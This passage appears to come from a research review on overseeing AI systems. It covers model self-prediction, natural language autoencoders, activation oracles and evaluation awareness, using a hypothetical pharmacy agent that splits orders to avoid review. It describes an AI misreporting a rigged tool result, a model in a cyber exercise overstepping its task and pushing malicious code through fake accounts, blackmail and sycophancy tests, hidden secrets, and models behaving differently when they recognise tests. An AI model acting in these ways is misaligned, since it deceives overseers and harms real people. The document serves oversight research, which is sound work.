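
### Asking a model what it would do

An overseer could also ask the model how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own results on nine tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For each test, they correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across conditions, such as the subject of the question.

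| What the prediction used | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its account of itself after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its account of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

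The models seem to have answered from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Asking them about themselves mostly added a bias in their own favour. They estimated that their rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The largest models were somewhat better at predicting the behaviour of AI assistants, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested also overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve.

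The pharmacist would therefore usually learn more from how other models behave in her situation than from asking her agent what it would do. But on one test of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, other models' behaviour did not help predict what an agent would do, and the models' accounts of themselves were hardly better.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

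A model might still have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by training two models on the same record of one model's behaviour. The questions were simple, such as what the second character of that model's answer to a prompt would be, or whether the answer would be an even number.

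After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o's. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when the question was whether hints or objections from the user would change the model's answer, which matters more to an overseer. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so about Llama 76.5 per cent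 of the time.

Later results conflict:

- Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 points higher.
- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.
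- Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each was as good at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself.
- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposed asking models about their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models could judge their own setting no better than other models'.

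*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a possible explanation for some of the positive results. Models predict other models better when the two are similar, and a model is most similar to itself. On this view, a closely related model should predict a model's behavior almost as well as the model itself does.

Oversight would benefit if models had little privileged access to their own behaviour, because a developer could then ask a separate model to predict an agent's behaviour from its record and avoid the agent's bias in its own favour. Blandfort and Pawar gave each model's past results to the model itself and to Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude's predictions were better (a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19).

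### Training models to describe themselves

Some models can describe a behaviour they learned in fine-tuning without being trained to describe it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 choices that followed invented preferences. The preferences were five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. The researchers never showed the model the weights, but it could report them with some accuracy in a separate conversation. Ordinary models could not guess them, so common sense about what people prefer does not explain the result.

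However, the model may have recalled a fact about its preferences that fine-tuning had stored, without observing its own decision-making. An overseer might not care as long as the report is accurate, but a stored fact could go out of date when further training changes the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found a related problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described how they used to behave. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model's parameters is enough to produce such self-descriptions, but the ability is specific to one kind of behaviour.

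Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training models on the measured effects of edits to prompts. The training improved the models' predictions about prompts from a different source and about a kind of test that the training did not include. The models predicted almost as well as Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training. The method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint but only 2 points on more general questions.

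Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This matters because an explanation could point an overseer to a cause she had not considered, while a yes-or-no prediction covers only an edit she has already thought of.

### What people expect after seeing a few answers

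People also form expectations without a description, by watching a system succeed or fail and guessing how it will do elsewhere. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. The guesses followed consistent patterns that a program could predict.

Language models do not always have the abilities people expect. A pharmacist who sees her AI agent convert a difficult dose correctly may feel sure it can count boxes and stop checking its counts. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people choose to give them. This can happen because a strong model's successes encourage people to use it on tasks where it fails, whereas a weaker model's failures discourage them. Current models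 make different mistakes from GPT-4, so developers would need to repeat the study to know where people's expectations are wrong today.

This suggests that a good description should focus on behavior the reader wouldn't expect. The pharmacist already expects the agent to handle routine antibiotics well, so telling her that adds little, but telling her that it miscounts part-used boxes would change what she checks.

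### Rare and costly cases

Scores in all these experiments are averages, so rare cases hardly affect them. If the agent places one dangerous order in 10,000, a description that reveals when those orders occur would raise the pharmacist's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points over always predicting a safe order. The description would get a perfect score on the gain measure that Mayne and colleagues use, but only if the test included a dangerous order, and a random sample may well contain none.

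Karvonen and colleagues studied only behaviours that occurred in at least 30 per cent of replies, because they could not reliably measure how an edit affected rarer ones. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also note that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not hold for a model that is trying to hide something.

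Most of the questions had two possible answers, while an agent's work can involve hundreds of steps. When Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own behaviour on longer tasks, they saw only the opening situation, and much of what happened later depended on events they could not foresee.

A hospital could make the test more relevant by choosing, for example, 50 orders that had caused trouble and 50 similar ones that had not. Pharmacists would predict the agent's decision on each, with and without a description. The result would show whether the description helps with known kinds of failure, but not whether it helps with new ones.

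## Are the descriptions true of the system?

The chief pharmacist can check a summary of her agent's orders against the orders themselves, but nobody has a known correct description of an activation to compare a verbalizer's output with. Because the verbalizer is a language model, its descriptions will read well whether or not they are true.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and what they can test depends on what a claim is about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates claims that can be checked against the input, claims that can be checked against the activation, and claims about the model's whole computation, such as what it plans or intends. Anyone can check "the user is asking about an antibiotic" by reading the conversation, but the claim the pharmacist needs, "the agent wants to avoid review", can't be checked that way.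 Most published error rates cover only claims about the input, so claims about intentions could be more or less accurate than those rates suggest.

### Facts the researchers already know

When researchers set up a situation themselves, they know something that an activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests that rely on such knowledge to evaluate their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one model describes an activation and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Scores rose as the rebuilding improved. But the team points out that a language model that read the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore compare one NLA with another, but they don't show that NLAs add anything to reading the input.

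Bazzani and Mossing tested the harder question of whether an NLA's descriptions show what caused a model's mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a mark beside the right option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge model then tried to tell from the NLA's description alone whether the mark was the cause. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes that improved the NLA on other tests helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, descriptions are better evidence of what information a model has taken in than of why it acted.

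Judge models also make mistakes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) avoids these mistakes by using two artificial scenarios, a story and a marketplace. Because researchers generate the text by filling in fixed templates, they can compute exactly what each activation could hold. The templates are much simpler than the emails and stock records that a pharmacy agent reads.

### Agreement with other tools

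Researchers can also check a description by seeing whether a different transparency tool supports it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then gone back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Dictionary entries for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the question, and they influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

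The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They based this on where the word appeared, and the graph does not test it.

Across many texts, the entries of a sparse autoencoder generally supported the NLA's explanations. But the entries are broader than the claims, so an entry for Korean history would fit a true claim about one king and a false claim about another equally well.

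*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues for a stricter check, which is to change the internal state and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Anthropic researchers did this with Claude Haiku 3.5, after asking it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph suggested that Haiku first represented "Texas". When they replaced that representation with one for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would have failed this test. In NLA training, by contrast, the only check on the verbalizer's text is a reconstructor trained alongside it.

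Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run some stricter experiments. In one, editing "reward" to "penalty" made Opus choose odd numbers more often. The critique accepts that the state affects the choice but argues that it need not be a belief about rewards, since a representation of the task's instructions would respond in the same way. This objection matters little for changing the behaviour, but a great deal for deciding whether a model is secretly pursuing a reward.

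### Looking for a hidden code

A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor would be a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one. Anthropic's main evidence against such a code is that shuffling, paraphrasing or translating the explanations barely lowered the reconstruction score, and this small loss did not grow during training. Two harsher rewrites, removing contradictory claims and cutting the text to two or three sentences, lowered the score a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to lost information, which is plausible, but it means that these two rewrites can't show whether a private code exists.

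Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, expecting to find a private code. A language model that was not part of the NLA rewrote 60 explanations without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the rebuilt activation 2.1 per cent as far as substituting an explanation of a different conversation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 per cent as far, as expected, since shuffled English loses meaning for people too. About one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25 per cent, and a reader could not have told which from the text.

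Given the two experiments, the errors in today's NLAs probably do not come from a hidden code. The experiments cannot show that the descriptions are accurate, because a false sentence in plain English passes all of these tests.

### Removing one claim at a time

The reconstructor can help test individual claims. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the explanation should make the rebuilt activation less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the claims in each explanation that someone could check against the input, and judge whether each was true. Deleting true claims reduced accuracy more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text reduced it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But these differences appeared only in averages over many explanations, so the method is a weak test of any single claim.

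The NLA's claims about themes were true more often than its claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, it got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred over the last ten tokens of a text were also true more often than claims that appeared once. A developer investigating the pharmacy agent could therefore have the NLA describe ten neighbouring tokens, take "staying under a limit" seriously if it kept coming up, and ignore a supplier's name that appeared in only one description.

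The proportion of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. This surprised Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who had thought more training might reduce it, since true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones.

### How many claims are false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model used only the explanation to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. Another received both the explanation and the text, split the explanation into separate claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

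| Model | Questions about the text answered correctly from the explanation | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

An explanation can therefore be informative even when most of its claims fail the check. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text stated someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names.

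The right-hand column overstates the number of false claims. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so a correct claim that a model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported. A reader still can't tell which unsupported claims are true.

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults both rose. This conflicts with the flat rate Anthropic measured on Claude, though the two studies used different models and judges. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the claims more reliable.

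### A false description with a high score

Suppose an activation contains only three numbers. The first represents what the pharmacy agent is ordering, and the second represents how close the order is to the £5,000 limit. The third represents the agent's reason, and is positive for avoiding review and negative for following a supplier's cap. Real activations do not divide so neatly. When the agent places its second £4,800 order, the activation is (8, 6, 1). The average activation is (0, 0, 0), so the squared distance from the average is 64 + 36 + 1 = 101, and the score for this activation is 1 − (squared error / 101).

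| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic order just under the limit, to avoid review | (8, 5, 1) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Antibiotic order just under the limit, because of a supplier's cap | (8, 5, −1) | 5 | 0.95 |
| Complaint about a late delivery | (−5, 2, 0) | 186 | −0.84 |

The description with the wrong reason scores 0.95, far above the 0.6 to 0.8 average for Anthropic's NLAs, but it would lead the pharmacist to leave the agent's permission in place. Almost all of the score comes from the subject and the amount. Training favours the true reason by only 0.04, and a verbalizer with limited space might gain more by adding details about the antibiotic. If this layer contained no information about the reason, the activation's last number would be 0, both reasons would score the same, and training would favour neither.

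### Identifying an activation without describing it

Experiments with real verbalizers have also found that a description can identify its activation and still misstate what the model read. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a method much like the NLA. When the reconstructor turned a description back into an activation, the nearest match among 1,000 activations was the right one 95.7 per cent of the time. But when Qwen3-8B read a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was of Sarah giving away marbles.

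Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on the same activations. Using the last token, a probe identified a text's sentiment correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a language model that read the description. On a test of which language a text was in, the probe scored 99.5 per cent and the descriptions 50.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. Adding texts in other languages to the training raised the descriptions' score to 78.5 per cent. When Qwen was about to give a two-digit answer to a multiplication, a probe always found the first digit, but only 52 per cent of the descriptions contained it.

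Chalnev's explanation is that training rewards text that puts the reconstructor into a state like the original, and a good guess at the original passage does this well. His training run was small and his descriptions were limited to 128 tokens, so these scores don't show the best the method can do. The arithmetic result still shows that a verbalizer can leave out information that is clearly in the activation.

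Denamganaï tested whether explanations that identify the right activation also describe it accurately. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor converted several explanations into activations, and Denamganaï checked which came closest to the real one. The NLA's own explanation came closer than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with a single claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", it came closer only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Altering a claim added an average of 0.06 degrees to the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, while substituting another conversation's explanation added 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact added 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to new wording than to a false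 claim.

The setup favoured the NLA in one respect, because the reconstructor compares its results with the real activation, which a human overseer cannot do. But Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's explanation was true, and Lek and colleagues found that most claims by a released NLA for the same model lacked support in the text. If the same was true here, some alterations replaced one false claim with another, and no test could have told them apart. The true figure may therefore be higher than 60.2 per cent. The experiment also used only one NLA, and the comparison with altered claims covered only 35 conversations.

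### What the input already reveals

A verbalizer adds nothing if it only repeats what an overseer could learn from the conversation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for this by giving the describing model only the original input and the question. That model did as well as a verbalizer with activations on some of the tasks researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. Success on those tasks is therefore no evidence that a tool can read a model's internal state.

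Activation oracles are especially open to this doubt, because much of their training consists of predicting nearby words. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, call this text inversion and designed a test to rule it out. They gave Qwen3-32B problems in two versions, one with a swimming pool's length and width and the other with only its area. They then collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in Qwen's working on both versions, although in one version Qwen lacked information it needed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59 per cent of the cases where nothing was missing.

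An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activations. Jakkli et al. used an oracle to test whether Qwen was hiding information about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle answered well, but it is a copy of Qwen and learned the same facts. On some subjects it revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training as an oracle had weakened the censorship.

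However, oracles can evidently read information that is missing from the text, at least when researchers have deliberately put it into the model. The best evidence comes from the Taboo game that Karvonen and colleagues used, in which the secret word appears nowhere in the text. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 possible words, so it could be right no more than one time in 20. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles, and all of them did better than that. Jakkli and his co-authors found something similar when they pushed Qwen's activations slightly towards the idea of a pirate. A language model that read Qwen's output detected no change, but the oracle did.

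### Oracles on safety-relevant tasks

Jakkli and his co-authors found that this ability mostly did not extend to questions that overseers care about. Of 77 answers about Qwen's reasoning on subjects from geometry to physics, 49.4 per cent were too vague or generic to be useful. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle kept giving "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.

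Another test, with only 20 prompts, looked at sycophancy. In the sycophantic cases, Qwen changed its answer to match a preference the user had expressed, then justified the new answer without mentioning the preference. The oracle had to distinguish these cases from ordinary ones. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random sycophantic case a higher score than a random ordinary one, was 0.60 with activations from the whole reply. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on the same examples it had trained on.

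The oracle did somewhat better at working out why Qwen was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning. About 10 per cent of its answers were specific and correct, and about 5 per cent remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. On only 15 four-option questions, the oracle was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a model given only the text.

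Bauer and colleagues, who include Nanda, replied that some of these tests underrate oracles. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which makes their accuracy look like chance, although they give "yes" a higher probability when it is the right answer. On one sycophancy task, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUC was 0.83. The bias toward "no" cannot fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUC, so the two tasks probably differed in difficulty. Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles need more than one activation to explain why a model reconsiders. An oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last token and 2.10 when it was given the last 50, which was better than Qwen scored when it read the full text.

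Bauer and colleagues then changed how they trained the oracles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first but should be answerable from the model's activations on it. The oracle therefore gains little by reconstructing the text. This change alone raised the average score on their new set of tests, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. Answers became more specific and included fewer invented details. Bauer and colleagues still warn that the improved oracles hallucinate often, and that reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same insight.

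### Whether a tool can signal doubt

An overseer could tolerate many wrong answers if the tool marked them as doubtful. A tool is well calibrated when, for instance, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles to name Taboo words, with 6,000 samples per oracle, and compared several ways of estimating confidence.

The oracles' stated confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right on 22 per cent of the samples. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher confidence scores, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

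Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up measured confidence better than asking the oracle to rate its own. In one example, an oracle gave itself 100 per cent for both a right and a wrong answer, while repeated sampling gave 75 per cent to the right one and 10 per cent to the wrong one. Giving the oracle the list of 20 possible words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them worked better still. The most confident half of its answers were then right at least 90 per cent of the time. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden aim has no such list.

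Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. For every 1,000 questions about Taboo words, the oracle gets about 466 right and 534 wrong without this filter. With the filter, it answers about 194, of which 183 are right and 11 wrong. This helps someone who acts on each answer, because a false alarm could lead them to act wrongly. But the filter leaves about four-fifths of the questions unanswered, so it is a poor choice for someone who wants to be sure that nothing has been missed.

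Agreement also fails against consistent mistakes. If an oracle has a habit of answering "10" or "12", more samples will only repeat the habit.

### Blind spots from fine-tuning

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on the model under suspicion were worse than an oracle trained on the original model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained an oracle on each copy's activations and another on the original Qwen's.

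In the clearest case, where the copies had trained only on the game and gave helpful hints, the oracle from the original model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles from copies with a different secret named it 71 per cent of the time, and oracles from copies with the same secret named it 35 per cent of the time. On a model that kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the leaf oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse.

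The information had reached the oracle, since a probe could still find the word in its activations. Undoing the fine-tuning in a group of the oracle's middle layers also made it more likely to output the word. The oracle seems to have learned not to report a concept that was present throughout its training. The differences were smaller for copies that refused outright to discuss the secret, and the study covers one model and one game. Even so, an auditor should also use an oracle trained on the unmodified model, and should treat a specially trained oracle's failure to report anything as weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

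### Rewards that favour the truth

Reconstruction does not directly reward truth, so several researchers have looked for training that does. Denamganaï proposes also rewarding the verbalizer when its text distinguishes a true account from a false one that differs in a single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* instead proposes training the model under study to make its activations easier to decode, and measures how much this worsens the model's predictions of text. A developer who did this would oversee a slightly different model from the one it first built.

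Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task, pointing out that the usual score can give no credit for true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two average to (0, 0), as all four do. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. The same guess also has an average error of 2 without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

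The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the blur. If the blurred copy is about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now identifies the original and earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with fewer writing faults and a slower rise in unsupported claims than ordinary NLA training.

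Flow-NLA can still reward an unsupported claim if the claim helps the reconstructor. Lek and colleagues considered also rewarding agreement with the source text, but decided against it because it would steer the verbalizer away from information that only the activation contains.

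## Can descriptions reveal behaviour that tests miss?

Suppose the chief pharmacist had tested her ordering agent for a month before relying on it, using a copy of the stock records and invented suppliers, and it never split an order. If the agent could tell that the suppliers were invented, she would have learned only how it behaves in trials. Developers face the same problem when they test a model before release. A description of the model's internal state might help them by showing that the model recognised the test, or by revealing an aim that the test did not bring out. So far, descriptions have given investigators useful leads of both kinds, but no experiment has shown that a model is safe when its descriptions contain nothing alarming.

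### Models that recognise tests

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This misses models that recognise a test but don't write about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) gives an example from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models about interactions they had just finished. Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent of the tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, so anyone relying on unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

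Good behaviour in a test may reflect either a model's training or its awareness of being tested. In 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness may not.

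### Measuring awareness that a model does not mention

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But a natural language autoencoder (NLA) described its activations with the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

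Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a measurement. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another language model, the grader, decided whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness. The difficult part was separating descriptions that refer to a test from descriptions that only mention the type of task. "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a coding benchmark, counted as awareness, while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

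Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers could not check the measure against the truth. Instead, they changed the situation in three ways that ought to make the model more or less likely to think it was in a test:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic gives figures of 26 per cent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16 per cent for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. On ordinary conversations from its public chat service, the figure was below 1 per cent.
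- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose with a push towards the idea and fell with a push away from it.
- They had Claude rewrite test questions to look like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. Across 11 evaluations, the measure either stayed the same or fell, though several of the drops were small enough to be chance.

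The researchers also applied the measure to 50 real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff and flagged two. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the mistakes were understandable. With so few flags, the grader must be far more accurate on ordinary coding than its 97 per cent agreement suggests. If it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of descriptions of ordinary work, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 78 per cent of transcripts, because each one gives it 50 chances to go wrong. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate of false alarms could be above 10 per cent, so a reading of 6 or 7 per cent on an evaluation means little.

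The experiments show that the measure moves in the right direction, but a reading of 20 per cent does not mean that the model suspects a test in a fifth of cases. The choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary and affects the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

The difference between tests and real use may also reflect activations that record a question's resemblance to an exam question, without the model treating the situation as a test of itself. A pharmacist can recognise the style of a licensing exam in a colleague's question without thinking that she is sitting one. The steering experiment doesn't settle this, because the researchers built the push from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and the NLA may have detected only that push.

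The measure also missed awareness that the model had stated in writing. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA detected awareness less often than readers of the text did. Sampling explains part of the gap. If the model voices its suspicion in 40 tokens of a 4,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage about 60 per cent of the time. But even the tokens next to the written suspicion produced descriptions that did not mention it, and the researchers do not yet know why. An overseer should not treat a low reading as evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

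### A model that marks its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 synthetic documents. The documents described a fictional company whose models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. Qwen learned to add the sign, but it also wrote at length about whether it was in a test. Further training on edited examples removed most of those remarks and kept the sign. Researchers could then use the sign to tell whether the model had treated each question as a test.

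They used this label to assess ten probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian Lens (a tool that turns an activation into a list of likely words), and activation oracles. They built every tool on the original Qwen, so that none could simply learn what the sign meant, and applied each one to activations from before the sign appeared. None was consistently better than guessing.

Probes look better when researchers score them on identifying where a text came from. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the best probe for each model separated test inputs from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, although the models showed no awareness of being tested in more than 93.9 per cent of their answers. A benchmark question comes from a test whether or not the model treats it as one, so the probes show only that activations differ between the two kinds of text. The pharmacist needs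 to know how her agent interpreted the text.

When its instructions identified it as one of the fictional company's models, the marked model added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but to only 5 per cent on a set of harmful requests and 0.2 per cent on simulated agent tasks that tempt a model to misbehave. It mostly recognises exam questions, so it provides little evidence about how models recognise safety tests. Its training may also have altered its activations in ways that make tools built on the original model less accurate. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs. Running one on the marked model would directly check the Opus 4.6 measurements, because the sign provides a known answer, which those measurements lacked.

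### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and the studies that Donnelly and colleagues cite conflict on whether it does. In some, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

Anthropic now looks for awareness of being tested that affects a model's actions. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge model scores each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic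 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects these figures and objects that the system card barely estimates how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the audit would be too reassuring if the model behaved better when it suspected a test, and too alarming if it misbehaved because it thought nothing was real.

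Steering could supply part of the missing estimate. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier model that other researchers trained to add type hints, notes on what kind of data a program expects, only when it was being evaluated. Steering the model towards thinking it was in real use made the hints less common. A developer could do the same with a safety test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2 of 1,000 test conversations, in 9 of 1,000 when steered away from awareness of being tested, and in 2 of 1,000 when steered equally strongly in a random direction. The developer should then treat the original figure as too low. This method doesn't require knowing exactly what the model believes, but it does require that the steering remove only the model's awareness of being tested.

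### Finding a flaw that researchers planted

Besides awareness, a test can miss an aim that a model acts on in ways nobody thinks to connect. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then see whether investigators who have not been told what it is can find it.

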